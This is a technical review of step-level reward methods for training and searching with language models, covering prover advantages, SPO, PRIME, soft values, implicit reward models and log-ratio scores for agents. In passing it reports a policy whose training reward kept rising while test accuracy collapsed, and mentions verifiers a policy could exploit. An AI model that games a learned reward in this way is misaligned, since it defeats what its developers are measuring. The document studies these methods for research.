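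Best-of-N is also a weak comparison for judging the prover, because it doesn't search over steps. Beam search guided by Q^π plus the prover's advantages needed an eighth of the computation to reach the same accuracy as beam search guided by Q^π alone. In a preliminary test, it was also eight times as efficient as a search rule from the earlier system AlphaLLM that favours prefixes whose next steps vary widely in value.

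An appendix gives a further explanation of the gains. At each step of a solution, the team predicted the final outcome by checking whether a score was above a threshold. Predictions based on the effective reward were wrong less often than those based on the learned verifier's estimate of Q^π, especially at early steps. An exact Q^π would predict at least as well as the effective reward, because it is the probability of the outcome being predicted. The result therefore suggests that the verifier's estimates contain errors, and part of the effective reward's benefit in search may come from compensating for them.

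Setlur and colleagues also compared provers built from each of the three Gemma models, at a beam size of 16. In the published version, each prover was the best-of-4 policy built on one of the models. The 9B model gave the best prover for the 2B base policy, and the 27B model gave the best prover for the 9B base policy. For the 27B base policy, the prover built from the 9B model was better than the one built from the 27B model. That last result is the clearest evidence from search that a weaker prover can help a stronger policy, although it comes from one family of models and one set of problems.

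### Training with prover advantages

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the team first trained the 2B and 9B models on their own correct solutions, then continued with either the outcome reward alone or the effective reward. The 2B model ran for 10,000 iterations with α = 5, and the 9B model for 5,000 with α = 3.

| | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH500 with the effective reward (mean of three runs) | 25.8% | 55.7% |
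| Gain over the model before reinforcement learning | 11 points | 15 points |
| Gain over outcome-only training | 7 points | 6 points |
| Reduction in iterations to match outcome-only training | 6 times | 5 times |

The main text reports a gain of more than 7 points over outcome-only training for both models, but the training curves in the appendix show a gain of 6 points for the 9B model. Accuracy varied by less than 0.3 points between runs.

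With α at 3 or 5, the prover's advantages are a large part of the reward. When α = 5, a step that raises the prover's chance of success by 0.2 adds 1.0, the same as a correct final answer. Most values of α from 0.5 to 6 still beat outcome-only training to some degree, which suggests that the prover and the base policy mostly agreed on these problems.

The original 2B model was the best prover for both base policies, even though the 9B model was already stronger before training began. The team tried to make the 9B model a better prover by discounting its success for every further step it needed, so that prefixes containing useful work would score higher. The discounted 9B prover still did worse than the plain 2B prover. A strong model tends to start its own solution instead of building on what the base policy has written, so it needs about the same number of steps from any prefix.

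Replacing the prover's advantages with the original base policy's Q-values made training fail. Test accuracy fell quickly while the training reward kept rising.

Training on prover advantages also kept the model's solutions more varied. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the 2B model trained this way solved at least 7 percentage points more problems than the outcome-trained model. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained model did worse than the original fine-tuned model. Outcome rewards penalise every step of a failed solution equally, while the effective reward can still favour the good steps. With beam search, the PAV-trained model solved some problems in 16 or 32 attempts that the original model had failed to solve in 256.

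PAV training reduced computation by less than it reduced iterations, because the team's software ran the verifier separately on each of about ten prefixes per solution. To reach the same accuracy with the 2B model, outcome-only training took 5.9 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, 2.4 times as many as the 2.5 × 10¹⁸ for PAV training. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning. Labelling the verifier's training data took about six million rollouts for each policy, whereas 10,000 iterations with 32 solutions each produce only 320,000 solutions. The labelling is easier to justify if the same verifier is used for several training runs or many searches.

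### Prover advantages without a trained verifier

Setlur and colleagues suggest avoiding verifier errors by running the prover during training. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this with little extra compute. SPO already estimates V^π at several points in each solution by sampling completions from the current policy. The best-of-N formula converts each estimate into the value for a best-of-N prover, and subtracting neighbouring values gives A^μ. The prover then improves along with the policy, and training needs no separate verifier that the policy could exploit.

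This extension appears in an appendix, without results. The formula is nonlinear, so applying it to a noisy estimate of the success rate gives a biased result. With nine rollouts and a true success rate of 0.1, the best-of-9 value is 0.61, but converting the observed success rates gives 0.46 on average. An unbiased alternative is to record the share of all possible groups of K sampled rollouts that contain a success. With K = 9 there is only one group, so the estimate is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, which is Math-Shepherd's hard label.

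SPO's main experiments use the policy's own advantages and so test the case μ = π. The version for short solutions cuts the text into segments, ending each one at its fifth token to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9. It applies each segment's advantage only to those low-probability tokens. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for RhoMath 1.1B.

| Method | All tokens | Low-probability tokens only |
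|---|---|---|
| GRPO (one advantage per solution) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO (one advantage per segment) | 55.0% | 56.7% |

More precise credit helped even though exact advantages would not change the direction of the average gradient. This agrees with the VinePPO results and is a reason not to dismiss a policy's own advantages. But restricting training to low-probability tokens also achieves much of the gain over GRPO, without extra rollouts.

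For long solutions, Guo and colleagues arrange the rollouts in a tree. Each of three levels branches six ways, giving 216 solutions per problem, and the value of a branching point is the average value of its branches. Training also uses these rollouts, so few are wasted. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then 4,000. On MATH500, the model scored 73.6% with the shorter limit and 82.8% with the longer one, compared with 62.0% and 75.2% for GRPO. With 32,000 tokens the gap nearly disappeared, at 84.8% against 84.0%, so most of the benefit was in reaching answers with fewer tokens.

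### When the base policy never succeeds

Prover advantages should be most valuable when the outcome reward is always zero, because the policy then has nothing else to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this with a search problem. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and must write the path from the centre to a given end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved this problem in training.

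The four methods compared all ended with a success rate of zero: outcome rewards alone, VinePPO, progress rewards with a best-of-4 prover, and a method that trains the model to get at least one of N attempts right. On a smaller graph, with three branches of three nodes, the model started at about 20% and learned the task with all four methods.

The best-of-4 prover failed, as the formula implies, because a policy that never solves a problem in one attempt also never solves it in four. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore built provers from two models that could do the task. One had trained on graphs with five branches of five nodes and solved about 65% of the hard problems. The other had also trained on the hard graphs and solved about 85%. The best-of-4 provers built from these models gave non-zero advantages to 50% and 60% of steps, respectively. The base policy still never solved a problem,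 and its output often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh attribute this to poor alignment between the provers and the base policy.

An overly strong prover and noisy value estimates are also plausible causes. If every problem were equally hard, the best-of-4 versions of these models would succeed more than 98% of the time, which would make them the kind of strong prover Setlur and colleagues warn against. Prakash and Buvanesh estimated each value from only three rollouts. If a step leaves the success rate unchanged at 65%, the estimates before and after it still differ 67% of the time, and at 85% they differ 51% of the time. Chance alone could account for most of the non-zero advantages. Training multiplied them by α = 5, while the outcome part of the reward stayed at zero.

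The result is also relevant to Theorem 3.1, which as printed guarantees improvement whenever the prover's advantages vary and don't conflict with the base policy's. In the corrected calculation, both terms vanish as the base policy's advantages approach zero, so an update then brings almost no immediate improvement. The prover can still help over many updates by leading the policy to prefixes from which the policy sometimes succeeds. This happened with the hidden token sequence, where the advantages were nearly exact and the network started as an imitation of a weaker version of the prover.

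The evidence against progress rewards comes from only one small model and one task, and Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own implementation of the method. Changing the training problems worked in their setting. When they made half of the problems graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard graphs from outcome rewards alone. Adding only graphs with two branches, or only graphs with two-node branches, did not help. A mixture of all four kinds did, so nobody had to work out in advance which easier problems would be useful.

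## Reading step values from a model's own probabilities

Reinforcement learning makes some steps more probable and others less probable, so comparing a model's probabilities before and after training might show which steps tend to earn reward, without rollouts or a separate verifier. For one common training objective, the comparison gives exact advantages, but for a policy that training may never reach.

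### Soft values

Many training methods hold the policy π close to a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model from which training started. They maximise

E_π[R] − β · E_π[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where y is a complete solution. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets its price.

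To find the best policy from a prefix s, let Z(s) = E_ref[exp(R/β)], an average over the completions that the reference policy writes from s. Reweighting those completions by their reward gives a new policy:

π*(y | s) = π_ref(y | s) · exp(R/β) / Z(s)

Solving this for R and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z(s) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. So π* is the optimal policy, and the highest value the objective can take is

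V_β(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β)]

This is the soft value of the prefix: the optimal policy's expected reward minus the penalty it pays. (A "soft label" is something else, the fraction of rollouts that succeed.) If the reward is 0 or 1 and the reference policy succeeds with probability V, the formula becomes

V_β = β log(1 − V + V e^(1/β))

| Reference policy's success rate | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
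|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With a large β, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy keeps the optimal policy close to it, and the soft value approaches the ordinary value. With a small β, the soft value approaches the reward of the best outcome that the reference policy could reach. If the reference policy succeeds 30% of the time and β = 1, the optimal policy succeeds 54% of the time and incurs a penalty of 0.12, so the soft value is 0.54 − 0.12 = 0.42.

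### Soft values as training labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the Qwen team) trained step verifiers on soft values in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. They sampled 16 completions from each step and applied the formula to the results. They collected about 260,000 solutions with 1.5 million labelled steps for each of two rollout policies.

They point out that the reference policy's completions are enough to compute the value of a policy that nobody has trained yet. Completions from the optimal policy would give the same number through a different formula:

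V_β(s) = −β log E_π*[exp(−R/β)]

In the running example with β = 1, the reference policy solves the bare problem 40% of the time and the optimal policy 64%. Both formulas give a soft value of 0.52.

When answers are either right or wrong, however, the soft value is a rescaled success rate, so the new labels contain no extra information. The rescaling stretches differences between low values and compresses differences between high ones, much as best-of-K values do. It also biases the labels when β is small. For a prefix with a success rate of 0.1 and β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.77, but labels from 16 completions average 0.63, mainly because all 16 completions fail 19% of the time, giving a label of zero.

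The measured gains are small. The team had each verifier pick the best of 16 solutions to each of many problems, then fine-tuned the policy on that verifier's choices. The table gives the fine-tuned policies' accuracy on MATH.

| Labels used to train the verifier | Mistral 7B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning on chosen solutions | 28.6% | 42.8% |
| Fraction of successful rollouts | 30.1% | 43.2% |
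| Hard labels | 32.0% | 43.6% |
| Soft values | 32.8% | 44.2% |

### The log-ratio as an advantage

Adding up π* over all the completions that begin with a step a gives the optimal policy's probability of that step:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(V_β(s′)/β) / exp(V_β(s)/β)

Here s′ is the prefix after the step. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = V_β(s′) − V_β(s)

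So β times the log-ratio of the two probabilities is a change in soft value. It is the soft advantage of π*, which includes the penalties π* will incur later in the solution. It differs from the ordinary advantages of both the reference policy and π*.

| First step | Reference policy, ordinary | Optimal policy at β = 1, ordinary | Optimal policy at β = 1, soft | Optimal policy at β = 0.1, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
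| a | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.19 | +0.04 |
| b | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.07 |

When β is small, the soft advantage of a step that leaves the solution unfinished is close to β log(V(s′)/V(s)), where V is the reference policy's success rate, so a step that doubles the success rate from 0.01 to 0.02 scores about as much as one that doubles it from 0.4 to 0.8.

*From r to Q* derives the relation token by token and allows a reward r at every token. The log-ratio term then equals r + V_β(s′) − V_β(s), which is potential-based reward shaping with the soft value as the potential. The paper also proves that every language model is the optimal policy for some reward. A log-ratio between two models is therefore an exact soft advantage for *some* reward, and training determines how closely that reward matches the intended one.

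The paper's experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses by raising the log-ratio of the preferred response above that of the other. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote summaries of Reddit posts. In a summary of one post about a job offer, the researchers changed a salary of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level job to a management job. The token scores picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how reliably the scores locate errors.

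The derivation also implies that searching for the most probable text under π* means searching for high reward. Beam search with five beams raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference ones by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the rate fell, which the paper interprets as over-optimisation of an imperfect learned reward.

A score of zero marks an average step for an ordinary advantage, but not for the log-ratio. Over tokens that the reference policy writes, the log-ratio averages −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policies differ. Over tokens that the trained policy writes, the average is positive. *From r to Q* uses the negative average to explain why DPO often makes even preferred responses less probable, since developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on those responses first.

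### Training on outcomes alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, turned the log-ratio into a way to build step verifiers. They trained a language model π_θ as an outcome verifier, but defined its score for a whole solution as

r_θ(y) = β log( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) )

The same log-ratio, computed over a prefix instead of the whole solution, then gives a step verifier, and the increase from one prefix to the next is the reward for a step. They call this an implicit process reward model. Their main result is that the score of a prefix s equals

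β log E_ref[exp(r_θ(y)/β)]

with the expectation over the reference policy's completions. The proof is short. The exponential is π_θ(y)/π_ref(y), and averaging it over the reference policy's completions cancels π_ref for everything after the prefix. The probabilities that π_θ gives to the possible completions add up to 1, which leaves the ratio for the prefix.

The proof doesn't depend on training, so the equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It shows that the prefix score is a soft value of r_θ, the model's own score. The prefix score is a soft value of the true outcome R only if r_θ matches R, up to a constant for each problem, on the completions that the reference policy could generate.

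Yuan and colleagues also prove that the prefix score lies between the average and the maximum of r_θ over completions. They liken these bounds to soft and hard rollout labels, and suggest that a score between them could avoid both the underestimates of value that soft labels give on hard problems and the overestimates that hard labels give. But the bounds again concern r_θ, which depends on the β used in training.

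One of their training losses is cross-entropy, which treats the logistic function σ(r_θ) as the probability that a solution is correct. This probability can't be accurate at their β = 0.05. The equation, applied to the bare problem, forces exp(r_θ/β) to average 1 over the reference policy's solutions. If 40% of those are correct, the average r_θ of the correct ones is at most 0.05 × log(1/0.4) = 0.046, which corresponds to a probability of 0.51. The model can give higher scores only to a small share of solutions, such as ones it has memorised, so it has to separate right from wrong mainly by lowering the scores of wrong solutions. If it did this perfectly, it would become the reference policy restricted to correct solutions, and its step rewards would be β log(V(s′)/V(s)).

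*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises the further problem that training fits the log-ratio of the whole solution, while the verifier's users read the log-ratios of prefixes. For a single solution, the loss constrains only the total, not how the model divides it among the steps. Any sensible division has to come from comparing many solutions that share prefixes or resemble each other.

Even so, the method chose among solutions about as well as rollout-based verifiers. Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems from Llama 3.1 8B and trained the same model on them. They then tested how well it chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH500 problems, using solutions from three different models. Average accuracy was 50.4% with the DPO loss and 48.4% with cross-entropy, compared with 47.8% for their own version of Math-Shepherd, which took 38.8 times as much computation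 as the cross-entropy version. A third loss, KTO, reached 45.7%. The cross-entropy verifier beat a majority vote only when its scores were used to weight the votes.

Yuan and colleagues also had the trained models solve MATH500 problems themselves. Accuracy fell from 45.2% for the original Llama model to 25.8% after DPO and 28.6% after cross-entropy training. An optimal policy can't succeed less often than its reference, because copying the reference would then score higher on the objective. The trained models ranked solutions well, so their log-ratios carried useful information, but those log-ratios can't have been the exact advantages of π*, the optimal policy for R.

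Dropping the reference policy from the scores made little difference either. For 64 solutions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the DPO verifier reached 72.2% with the reference policy and 73.2% without it. Best-of-N results are therefore weak evidence for the theory, since a score without the reference policy is no longer the advantage that the theory describes.

### Updating the implicit verifier during training

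A verifier that needs only final outcomes can keep learning while the policy trains, because the training run produces those outcomes anyway. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built a training method called PRIME on this. The policy, the verifier and the reference policy all start as copies of one fine-tuned model. Each round has four stages:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers.
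2. The method drops problems that are too easy or too hard. The project page for PRIME (2025) gives the accepted success rates as 0.2 to 0.8.
3. The implicit verifier scores every token by its log-ratio, then trains on the checked outcomes with cross-entropy.
4. The policy trains on the token scores and the checked outcomes together, after subtracting a baseline computed from the other solutions to the same problem.

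The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems.

| Training | Training steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 28.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 240 | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 80 | 36.8% |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9% |

PRIME reached the same training reward in 2.5 times fewer steps than outcome rewards alone. Updating the verifier was essential. A verifier copied from the starting model and updated throughout training did better than one first trained on extra rollouts.

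PRIME credits each token with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Without discounting, the intermediate terms in this sum cancel, as they do when successive changes in value are added. Apart from PRIME's other baselines, the implicit rewards then act as a learned outcome score with a separate baseline for each prefix. The gain therefore probably does not come from crediting each token with its own advantage. The prefix baselines can still reduce noise, and a learned outcome score can grade solutions more finely than right or wrong.

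PRIME's scores are also not values under the current policy. PRIME set the KL penalty on the policy to zero, so the policy could move away from the reference, which is the fixed starting model. PRIME updates its verifier on solutions from the current policy, but the soft value in Yuan and colleagues' equation still averages over completions from the reference.

### Agents whose actions cannot be undone

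Implicit rewards are most attractive for agents, because some of an agent's actions make rollouts impossible. Once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, nobody can return the outside world to its earlier state and try eight continuations. A simulated copy of the environment avoids this problem, but many real services have no such copy. Long tasks also make rollouts and human labels expensive.

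*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains an implicit verifier on pairs of complete runs, using the policy from before the latest update as the reference. Oh and colleagues skip this training. They take a released model that has already gone through reinforcement learning and an earlier checkpoint, and use the log-ratio of their probabilities as a step score, which they call the progress advantage. Unlike the progress measure of Setlur and colleagues, it doesn't use a prover.

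The earlier formula for the soft value doesn't hold when an agent's environment is unpredictable, as it often is. Suppose an agent's only option is to press a button that works half the time. The soft value is 0.5 for any β, but β log E_ref[exp(R/β)] gives 0.93 at β = 0.1, because the formula treats lucky outcomes as something a better policy could choose. Soft-value labels computed this way from an agent's completed runs would therefore be too high.

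The log-ratio survives this change. Let Q_β(s, a) be the soft value after action a, averaged over the replies that might follow. At each state, the optimal policy maximises

Σₐ π(a | s) [ Q_β(s, a) − β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) ]

This has the same form as the original problem, with Q_β in place of R, so the solution has the same form too:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q_β(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

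The soft value V_β(s) is β log Z(s), and rearranging gives

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = Q_β(s, a) − V_β(s)

Oh and colleagues prove this for any environment, provided the reference policy gives every action nonzero probability. An action's score doesn't depend on the reply that follows it. The scores over a run therefore leave out the effect of chance in the replies, so they no longer add up to the run's outcome minus the initial soft value.

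### Choosing runs, predicting success and locating failures

Oh and colleagues had two models attempt each task eight times and kept the run with the highest progress advantage (best-of-8 selection). The tasks came from BFCL (calling software tools over several turns), WebShop, AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) and the airline part of τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer. Each cell gives Gemma 4 4B's success rate, then Qwen3.5 9B's.

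| Test | Single run, most probable tokens | Average of eight runs | Run with highest progress advantage | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 19.0% / 42.5% | 17.5% / 38.5% | 19.0% / 42.5% | 22.0% / 48.0% |
| WebShop | 32.0% / 21.0% | 41.6% / 26.4% | 45.0% / 42.0% | 53.0% / 49.0% |
| AgentDojo | 48.5% / 94.8% | 38.8% / 89.0% | 43.3% / 91.8% | 48.5% / 94.8% |
| τ²-bench airline | 34.0% / 60.0% | 34.5% / 64.8% | 48.0% / 72.0% | 58.0% / 78.0% |

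The chosen runs always beat the average run. But on BFCL and AgentDojo, a single run that always took the most probable token did as well or better with an eighth of the compute. Averaged over the four tests, the progress advantage reached 38.8% and 62.1% for the two models. The best competing score for each model, from a trained verifier or the model's own confidence, reached 33.6% and 55.8%.

On WebShop with Qwen2.5 7B, it chose a successful run for 35 of 100 tasks, compared with 33 for a step verifier trained on WebShop and 31 for an average run. The figure rose to 38 when Oh and colleagues trained the policy on WebShop with reinforcement learning and used the model from before that training as the reference. This version is closer to the theory because the reference is the policy's actual starting point and the training included a KL penalty.

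They scored one run per task from each of four models to predict whether the run had succeeded. They evaluated these predictions using AUROC, the chance that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 50 airline tasks, the progress advantage averaged 0.78, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read and judged each run, averaged 0.64. On the 114 retail tasks, Claude did better, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.69 for the progress advantage.

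The airline figures are uncertain. Qwen3 14B solved only six of the tasks, and a reanalysis gave a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.96 for its score. Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement in general. In a separate test, Gemma 4 4B scored airline runs by the two larger Qwen models and reached 0.75 and 0.73, so the method may not need the monitored agent's own probabilities.

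In the airline tasks, successful and failed runs had different scores from the first steps. This difference is useful for early warning but hard to explain by progress alone. An advantage should not depend on how difficult the task is, so the early difference suggests that the log-ratio also reflects whether a task is easy or familiar.

The last application was finding the step that caused the failure in 184 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. The method selects the step with the lowest score. It was nearly as accurate as AgenTracer, a model trained for this task, on runs by a hand-designed system, although accuracy was low for every method.

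### How far trained models are from the optimum

The theorem holds exactly only for the optimal policy of the regularised objective. Real training stops early, uses limited data and updates one set of parameters for all problems at once. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they assume public models are close to the optimum, and that outsiders would find this hard to check without the training details.

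Many recent training methods also have no KL penalty and rely on clipping, which Oh and colleagues argue has a similar effect. They prove that if every probability stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of its value under the reference policy, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2, or 0.02 for ε = 0.2.

But clipping does not impose this condition. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) explains that PPO's clipping limits the change in probabilities between successive policies. Ten updates that each raise a token's probability by 20% multiply it by 6.2, and training may involve hundreds of updates. Even a single update can exceed the limit, because clipping only removes the incentive to go further. Keeping the policy close to the reference would not be enough either, because many policies are close to it and only one of them is π*.

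Choosing the reference model is also hard, because developers seldom release the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started. For most models, Oh and colleagues used the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The log-ratio then also reflects everything the model learned between the base model and the start of reinforcement learning, including its conversational style and the format of its tool calls.

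Qwen2.5 3B Instruct was trained on two puzzle games to test how much the choice of reference matters. The score was used to choose one of 128 runs for each of 64 starting positions. In Sokoban, where moves always work as intended, scoring with the true reference selected a successful run every time. Using the base model as the reference was only 4.1 points better than choosing at random. Averaging the parameters of the base and final models to make a reference recovered about 60% of the difference between the base model and the true reference. In FrozenLake, where a move works as intended only 80% of the time, all three references gave similar improvements but fell far short of always selecting a successful run. This is consistent with the theory, since success in FrozenLake depends partly on luck, which the score leaves out.

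However, parameter averaging does not always help. For Qwen3.5 9B on the airline tasks, it mostly made predictions worse, while a more elaborate method of merging the same two models mostly improved them. Oh and colleagues conclude that the reference should be neither too close to the trained policy nor too far from it.

In theory, the advantage of a step is the sum of the advantages of its tokens, but they combine token scores differently. They tried 25 combinations of a rule for combining tokens within a step and a rule for combining steps, using rules such as the mean, minimum, maximum or last value. The results above use the best combination for each test and model, and choosing it from the test results favours their method. For airline predictions, the best combination took the highest token score in each step and averaged these scores over steps, while for retail it took the lowest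 token score in the last step.

When one rule was fixed for each application, the progress advantage's average rank for choosing runs worsened from 1.5 to 2.4, which was still the best of eight methods. Its average rank for predicting success worsened from 1.6 to 3.8, second to Claude. The fixed rules were themselves chosen using the same test results, and the paper gives two different rules for choosing runs. The paper's comparison with plain probabilities also uses the best rule for each score. Across the eight prediction settings, AUROC averaged 0.73 for the log-ratio, 0.68 for the trained model's probabilities alone and 0.70 for the reference model's alone.
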